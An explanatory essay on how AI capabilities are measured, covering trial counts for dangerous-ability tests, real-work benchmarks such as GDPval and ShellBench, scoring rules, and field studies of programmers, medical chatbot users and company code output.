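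A test can also be too small to reliably clear a model whose success rate is acceptably low. Suppose the worrying rate is 1%, the evaluator runs 299 trials, and the model's true rate is 0.1%. The model has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once, and after even one success, 299 trials no longer rule out a rate of 1%. An evaluator who decides in advance to tolerate one success needs about 470 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which checks the running total after each trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. Evaluators cannot safely reduce the number of trials by stopping an ordinary test when they like the result, because that makes false clearances more likely.

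Testing for many abilities also raises the chance of at least one false clearance. If a model could do each of twenty dangerous tasks at exactly the worrying rate, an evaluator using the 5% standard would wrongly clear it on one of them, on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For twenty abilities and a worrying rate of 1%, this raises the number of trials needed per ability from 299 to 597.

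Many studies start from the opposite assumption, that AI makes no difference, and look for evidence against it. If 6 out of 20 people succeed at a task with a model's help and 4 out of 20 succeed without it, the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 17-point drop in the success rate to a 37-point rise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes standards for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, recommends equivalence testing in such cases. The researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and claim that there is no important effect only if the data rule out anything larger. The paper also warns that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks, because a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect when a study starts by assuming no effect. This differs from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's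 method, where a stricter standard makes it harder to claim safety.

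## Benchmarks built from real work

Puzzles and grammar tests are a poor guide to how well a model would do a job. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from office work, freelance projects and personal errands, and writers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Gizmodo wrote that the top models were "already closing in on the quality of work produced by human experts". United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

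The two articles were about different tests from the autumn of 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval, but completed only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard.

### Six benchmarks compared

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations write tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work the professional produced. Other experts in the same occupation compare that work with a model's version without being told which is which, though some could probably guess, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, quote a score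 of 74.9% for the later GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The AI's work must be good enough for a paying client to accept, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 16.1% (about 39 projects) in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the newer score. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, according to The Decoder.

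Other benchmarks replace the professional's work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Mercor, a training-data company, made one called APEX-Agents from the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers. Geo News (2026) reported in January that no model had reached 25% on it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, made AA-Briefcase. Each of its tasks is a project of several weeks, with the facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

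*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on personal tasks such as checking a bill or planning a trip. The researchers took more than 10 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share for research and grouped similar ones together. Developers then wrote 100 tasks that resembled the most common groups and filled a workspace for each task with a median of 188 files, some out of date or misleading. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses in the study, but the choice of harness hardly changed the average score.

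Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a test from working professionals' assignments. Agents completed about one in four tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Human work for comparison | Top score, model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | An expert rates the model's work as better than a professional's, or as good | Yes | 74.9%, GPT-5.2, quoted in June 2026 |
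| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Evaluators rate the work at least as good as a paid professional's | Yes | 16.1%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law | The work satisfies a rubric, according to a model that acts as judge | None in the score | 24%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 simulated office projects | The work meets every criterion | None in the score | 3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
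| Berkeley test | Assignments from working professionals | The agent completes the task | – | About 25%, leading agents, July 2026 |
| ShellBench | 100 personal tasks modelled on users' requests | The work meets every criterion for correctness and safety | None in the score | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index set nearly the same standard, work at least as good as a professional's, so most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores probably comes from differences in the work. The index's freelance projects are often visual or three-dimensional, while GDPval has many reports, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects also take longer. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work, against 5 hours for the GDPval tasks that experts graded. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives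 a total of over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project, so some projects are far longer than the median. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer.

GDPval also gives the model everything it needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, which left it to work out where to find data and how to present the result. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, likewise cites context to explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, because office workers combine messages, policy documents and spreadsheets. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out well-specified office tasks, but weaker evidence that it could replace the person who works out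 what needs doing.

Neither benchmark is a random sample of work. OpenAI chose occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, and the 220 tasks experts graded cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks in a US government database. The index covers only work that clients buy as self-contained projects. Someone who says AI can do 75% of knowledge work, or only 16%, is treating a score on selected tasks as a share of all the work people do.

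### How the scoring rule changes the result

Scoring rules can turn the same set of outputs into very different numbers. In this invented example, a model and a professional each do five tasks, and each task has ten criteria:

| Task | Criteria the model met | The model's mistake | Criteria the professional met | Would a client accept the model's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales summary | 9 | Did not name a source file | 9 | Yes |
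| Contract memo | 9 | Gave the wrong notice period | 10 | No |
| Travel plan | 9 | Included a dead link | 8 | Yes |
| Staff rota | 9 | Left out the date of issue | 9 | Yes |
| Letter to a tax office | 9 | Misspelled a street name | 10 | Yes |

The model met 45 of the 50 criteria, or 90%. A client would accept 80% of its work, and it did at least as well as the professional on 60% of the tasks. Its work on every task had at least one fault, so it scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule. The professional would score only 40% under the same rule. A low all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can replace people, unless people have taken the same test.

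Long rubrics make the all-or-nothing rule stricter. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass 35% of tasks with ten criteria and 4% of tasks with thirty. Fable 5 could therefore score 3% on AA-Briefcase even if its work is mostly right. But strict marking does not explain all of the low scores, because no model got even half marks on 31 of the 91 tasks. The Decoder reports that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

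ShellBench includes a real case much like the invented one. An assistant has to choose a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email says it has a private party that evening. Models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%). Only 152 attempts (29%) met all nine criteria, and 331 failed solely because they did not name the required files. Those attempts got the same mark as one that recommended a closed restaurant. The user had asked for the sources, so it is reasonable to penalize the omission, but the 29% greatly understates how well models resolve conflicting records.

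Comparing a model's work with a professional's has a different weakness, because work that loses may still be usable. OpenAI asked more experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. They thought the model's version was better in 23% of cases, and most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. By these ratings, the other 82% was usable, although only 39% beat the professional's. Work that wins may also be incorrect, since the professional's version may have had worse faults.

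A high win rate may still save little time, because someone has to check the work. On the graded GDPval tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce its version. If the professional tries the model once and does the whole task by hand whenever the model's version is worse, which happens 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 therefore saves only 11% of the time, although it works 90 times as fast as the professional. By this formula, a model has to win about 28% of its comparisons before it saves any time. The estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

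### Success once and success every time

Most benchmarks report how often a single attempt succeeds. That average does not show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks every time or on different ones each time. Koc and colleagues ran each task three times under identical settings. The table compares their results for GPT-6 Astra with results from MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers described in Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026). The figures in brackets are the results expected if every task had the same chance of success.

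| Test | Single attempt | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra, three attempts | 62.5% | 75.1% (94.7%) | 48.8% (24.4%) |
| MacAgentBench, best setup, four attempts | 73.7% | 85.2% (99.5%) | 58.6% (29.5%) |

Failures in both tests cluster on particular tasks. Astra succeeded in all three attempts on about 49% of tasks, failed all three on about 25%, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, and only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. For an agent that works overnight unsupervised, the relevant figure is the share of tasks it completes on every attempt. On ShellBench, that share was below half for the best model.

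Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence that a task is safe to leave to an agent, because the agent's true success rate could still be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). APEX-Agents uses a stricter measure that requires success in all eight attempts.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the marking. In ShellBench, another model checks whether each criterion is met. When Koc and colleagues had that model mark 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that produced identical work three times could therefore appear unreliable.

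### Twenty scripts for a statistics contest

Perrett and colleagues argue that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do because they rarely repeat a task or measure how large the errors are. In June 2026 they published a test that does both, using a contest that statisticians held in 2016. Teams in the contest had to estimate the effect of a treatment that had not been assigned at random, so people who received it may have differed from people who did not. Without seeing the data, each team wrote one program to estimate the effect in each of 7,700 datasets and give a 95% uncertainty interval, a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the outcomes artificially.

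Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and got twenty scripts. Three did not run, and five produced extreme errors. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human teams, and the other four were less accurate but avoided extreme errors. No script matched the best human entries, and the human results varied far less. With only twenty scripts, the true share that would roughly match the middle-ranking teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

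The largest errors were more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, whereas an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is already large. These figures are root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error), so one huge mistake can outweigh thousands of good estimates. If a script is wrong by *E* on one of 7,700 datasets and exactly right on the rest, its average error is *E*/7,700 and its root mean squared error is *E*/√7,700, about 88 times as large. In the published results, the ratios for the two worst scripts are 83 and 64, roughly what would result if nearly all the error came from one or two datasets. This is only suggestive, because errors in opposite directions that cancel out could also produce such ratios. Another of the five scripts had an average error of −2.8 and a root mean squared error of 3.07, so its estimates were far too low on most of the datasets.

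Whether these mistakes would matter in ordinary use depends on who sees the results. Anyone who ran the scripts would notice the three that crashed. A trial on one invented dataset would probably expose the script whose estimates were consistently too low, but could miss a fault that appears in one dataset out of thousands. An analyst who looked at the estimate from that fault would see at once that it was wrong, but an automatic system might pass it on to another program without detecting the error.

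Perrett and colleagues anticipate the objection that better instructions would have helped the model. They reply that writing such instructions takes expertise in statistics and programming, so a better result would partly reflect the prompt writer's skill. This is a good reply if the instructions recommend a statistical method. It is weaker if they only tell the model to run its script, fix any crash and check that the estimates are plausible. Coding agents can do this, and asking for it takes little knowledge of statistics. The study describes no such step. The human teams presumably tested their programs before entering them, so the study may be comparing people's finished entries with a model's first drafts.

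Testing would not have removed every problem. Nearly all the scripts, including the eight good ones, gave intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. A user would see a normal-looking result that overstated its certainty. Many of the human entries had this fault too, but usually to a lesser degree. The model also never chose Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, a method that has consistently ranked among the best for this kind of problem.

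All eight competitive scripts called an existing software package for the hard part of the analysis. The worst scripts tried to write a different method from scratch and made conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using a single unreviewed script from Codex 5.2 for this job. Perrett and colleagues also write that language models "cannot reason", citing earlier work that includes the Apple puzzle study, but their experiment does not test that claim.

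### Documents after twenty edits

Errors are harder to notice when each one becomes part of the material for the next step. Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), using documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation, recipes and computer code. To mark thousands of edits without writing a correct answer for each, they used pairs of instructions that cancel out. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

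The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, or twenty edits, and compared the document with the original after each pair. Their software ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but lowers the score when 200 g becomes 800 g. The table gives the average score of the three best models and the share of runs in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points.

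| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

These three models lost an average of 25% of a document's content, and the average across all nineteen models in the study was 50%. The damage was uneven. Large losses in a few edits caused about 80% of the total, and models often completed other edits almost perfectly. Better models had fewer large losses, and the first came later. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which people may find harder to spot.

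Futurism reported that leading models corrupted an average of 25% of the content in documents during complex assignments, but did not mention that this happened over twenty consecutive unchecked edits. After two edits, the same models had lost between 3% and 6%. The test represents full delegation fairly well, since people delegate work partly to avoid rereading it all, but it does not represent someone who reviews each change or restores an earlier version when something breaks.

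Two features of the test may have made the results worse than they would be with good editing software. In the main experiment, the model had to write out the whole document again for every edit, so it could change text it should have left alone. Laban and colleagues also tried giving four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, but the models lost another 6 points on average. The researchers describe this setup as basic and leave better ones to later work, so their result does not show that tools cannot help. The better models in this experiment used code more often.

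The damage also depended heavily on the material. Seventeen of the nineteen models could edit Python code through all twenty steps with almost no loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% in documents ten times as long. Seeing an agent work well on its code therefore gives a firm little evidence about how well the agent would edit its contracts.

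Short trials can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. Laban and colleagues also point out that scores are rising quickly. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of a document after twenty edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the study, kept 71.5%.

### Faults that make models look less capable

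A benchmark can also underrate a model because of faults that have little to do with the skill it is meant to test, such as failing to check how a file looks. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained black squares where a character had failed to display. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to avoid unusual characters and to look at its files as images before submitting them. With this prompt, the squares disappeared, the share of slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of comparisons that GPT-5 won rose by 5 percentage points.

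Rubric labels can also mislead. In the public part of ShellBench, the safety criterion that models failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the school run fails. Models failed this criterion in 422 of 531 attempts. Koc and colleagues found that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that part also fail answers for leaving something out, so the safety score partly measures whether an answer is complete. Forgetting the child could still have consequences, but someone trying to fix the problem would need to know whether the model omitted something or took a harmful action.

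Koc and colleagues also checked their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was one of the twelve models in the test. People marked a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. They disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes, so a fail was more likely to be wrong than a pass. Even so, the judge may not lower scores overall, because passes are much more common. On safety criteria, people overturned 7 of 17 fails and 3 of 84 passes. Models pass these criteria 94% of the time, so at those error rates 1,000 decisions would include about 25 wrong fails and 34 wrong passes.

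Under an all-or-nothing rule, however, one wrong fail is enough to fail a faultless answer, while an answer with two faults passes only if the judge misses both. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, about 15% of faultless answers to tasks with eight criteria will count as failures.

Faulty marking matters more as models improve. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks have a marking error that rejects correct work, a model that can do half the tasks will score 45%, and marking errors will account for only 9% of its failures. A model that can do 95% of the tasks will score 85.5%, and marking errors will account for about two-thirds of its failures. A perfect model will score 90%. A plot of these scores over time would level off just below 90%, and a reader might mistake that plateau for a limit of the technology.

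Benchmark makers can look for such errors by having people regrade a sample of both passes and failures.

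## Trials, surveys and incident reports from actual use

A benchmark usually measures what a system produces on its own. In ordinary use, a person decides what to ask, what background to give and whether to accept the answer, so the outcome depends on both the person and the model. That outcome can be much worse than what the model produces alone, and researchers can measure it only by studying people using the system. It is often hard to tell from such studies whether a poor outcome comes from the model, the user or the work around them.

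### Experienced programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

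Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random 50/50 draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have taken about 71 minutes with it and thought they had taken 48. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, who received a detailed description of the study, predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

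The programmers had to list their tasks before the coin toss, which avoids a problem in many other studies. If researchers count lines of code or completed changes, AI can raise the count without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The result measures the effect of having access to AI, not how many of the tasks the model could do. Programmers were free to ignore the AI, so some of the lost time came from using it where it did not help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less when programmers knew the code well, when the project was large and when the work depended on unwritten knowledge, though they call this evidence speculative. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the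 core of a solution for several of these projects but left out required tests or documentation. A model can therefore do much of a task and still slow down an expert who has to correct and complete its work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
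|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no change, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to these losses. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

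Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI would shorten seven of them by 5% and three by 60%. Using AI on all ten would cut the total time by 21.5%. If the programmer holds back the three tasks that would be painful without AI, even a perfectly run trial of the other seven will show a saving of only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI, to see how large a speed-up selection could hide, and does not offer the figure as a best guess.

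The first trial probably had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended tasks that were hard to describe. Randomisation allows a fair comparison between the tasks people submit, but it provides no data on the tasks they hold back.

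Other accounts of the follow-up make claims that its data don't support. METR's progress report for February 2026 says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, while the full post calls the same data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged, although that estimate went from 19% longer to 18% shorter. The mistake may come from METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to read as a slowdown.

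The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time, but not of how today's tools perform. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up programmers in the same setting.

### Medical knowledge that did not reach the user

Programmers can usually check an AI's work, but someone asking about an unfamiliar symptom often cannot. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as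 a search engine.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Compared with the models working alone, most of the drop was in identifying the condition, which the models had done excellently. The models' advice on what to do was right only a little over half the time even when they were given the whole scenario, so the users did not cause that weakness.

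When people ask a model about their symptoms, they may leave out an important one, the model may misjudge what it is told, or they may not recognise the correct suggestion among several wrong ones. Suppose, with invented rates, that users give enough information 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out 60% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 34%. A model that never made a mistake would raise it only to 36%. Keeping the model at 95% but raising both user rates to 80% would raise it to 61%. The example shows how a model can improve on medical exams without helping the public much.

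The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pain lasting an hour but did not say where it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The article attributes about half of the mistakes to users, although the researchers examined only about 30 conversations in detail.

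Two other participants had the same scenario of a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency department. The second message added sudden onset, a warning sign that doctors look for. But the first already included the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are also warning signs, so both the user and the model contributed to the bad advice. A model's answers also vary between runs, so both messages would need to be run repeatedly to learn how much of the difference came from the wording.

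To call an incomplete description "user error" is to assume that the user is responsible for giving a complete one. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Bean argues that chatbots should do the same, which would make asking good questions part of what evaluators test. OpenAI told reporters that its current models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the model in the trial, but the company's figure doesn't show whether they ask the right ones.

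The trial supports the narrow conclusion that these three chatbots did not help members of the public handle invented cases any better than their usual methods did. People may describe their own pain more fully, or less calmly, than pain they have read about. All three models are now old, and a new trial would be needed to establish whether their successors do better.

### Health questions people actually asked

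*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses real conversations rather than invented cases. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations included an answer rated 3 or lower, which the researchers count as high-risk.

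This is a rate based on a known number of conversations, which a collection of alarming screenshots cannot provide. But each conversation gets the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations are more likely to count as high-risk. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with one answer would have a 5% chance of counting, and a conversation with ten would have about a 40% chance. The share of people who had ever received a high-risk answer was higher than the share of conversations containing one, at between 52% and 62%.

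The rating also depends on a model's judgment. One of the researchers read a sample of 400 conversations and found a concrete fault in all 128 that Gemini had marked as high-risk. This supports the ratings somewhat, but someone looking for faults in a conversation already marked as risky will often find one. Blind ratings by doctors would be a stronger check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their scores measure risk and do not claim that anyone was harmed.

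Giving Gemini a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to lift weights, for example, may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who has just had surgery. Some of the rise could come from the prompt, since a list of someone's illnesses may make Gemini more likely to find danger. The profile also drew lasting health-related details from all of the user's earlier conversations, including any that ChatGPT could not see when it answered.

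The high-risk share rose with each generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, before GPT-5.2 did better in two of the countries. The models may not have become less safe, because people may bring harder questions to a model they trust more. Of the questions about symptoms and existing conditions, 33% to 48% were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. If those rates were 40% and 10%, and the share of symptom questions doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 16% to 22% with no change in the model.

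The donated conversations also have no control group, so they cannot show whether these people would have received better advice from a search engine, a relative or a pharmacist, or whether they could have seen a doctor at all. Researchers can answer that question with a randomised trial, but only for the people and cases it includes. A large sample of real conversations is useful for learning what people ask and where the answers go wrong.

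### A company that doubled its output of code changes

Workplace records cover far more people than trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged.

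The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

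The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a heavy workload might lead someone to use it more. Two other statistical methods give average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience.

They also checked whether developers had gamed the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers added more new features as well as making more routine changes. This is good evidence against the simplest kinds of gaming, but it doesn't show what the extra code was worth.

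The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

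The amount of human reviewing increased, which these percentages don't show. If they have the same baseline as the total, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original total to 32% of a total three times as large.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality had not collapsed. It could still have declined, since this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. But *Vibe Coding* reports a much larger dataset from the analytics firm Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. The Faros data come from many companies with different practices, while He and colleagues studied one company that gave developers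 unlimited AI tools and new systems for automatic review.

The gains also depended on the age of the code. AI use was associated with a 44% increase in output in parts of the code base created since 2022. In older parts the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the METR trial, where the projects were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. An honest pilot on a new product could therefore be a poor predictor of the gains on a company's older main product.

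### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from the first lines of code to the finished product. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows how many times the output of a developer using all the tools exceeded what it would otherwise have been, according to their estimates:

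| Measure | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

News reports usually contrast the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the first figure includes agents that work on a task without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's account of the study, that the researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases because such agents cannot release software directly. For the other tools, which complete code as a person types or write it alongside them, commits still rose much more than releases, by 140% compared with 30%.

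Demirer and colleagues explain it with what economists call weak links. Each stage of production needs the output of the previous stage and some human effort, and having more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, that value gives

output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

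With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code makes the first term vanish and raises output by only 26%, because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights the gain from more code has a ceiling while human effort is fixed.

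A small rise in finished products therefore does not show that a model is bad at writing code. But even if review is the weak link, the model is partly responsible for the delay, because reviewers spend some of their time on mistakes in its code. A more reliable model's code would need less review. Randomly assigning extra reviewers to some teams could help separate the explanations. If those teams' releases rose sharply, a shortage of reviewers had been holding them back. If reviewers spent most of the extra time rejecting or rewriting code, poor code quality would be the more likely cause.

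The early figures may also exaggerate how much useful work AI did. Seventeen times as many lines may not provide seventeen times as much function, since models can be wordy and people discard drafts more readily when they take no effort to produce. Some of the gap between the increase in lines and the smaller increase in releases would then come from how output was counted rather than from a bottleneck.

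Demand can limit the benefit too. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find, and the data do not show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

### What surveys of users and firms measure

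A survey can cheaply reach thousands of people and cover work that leaves no public record, but it measures what they believe. METR ran a survey on AI use in May 2026 and describes such surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, mainly because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. To say how much time AI saved, a respondent has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Shortly after doing the work, the programmers in METR's first trial were, on average, wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

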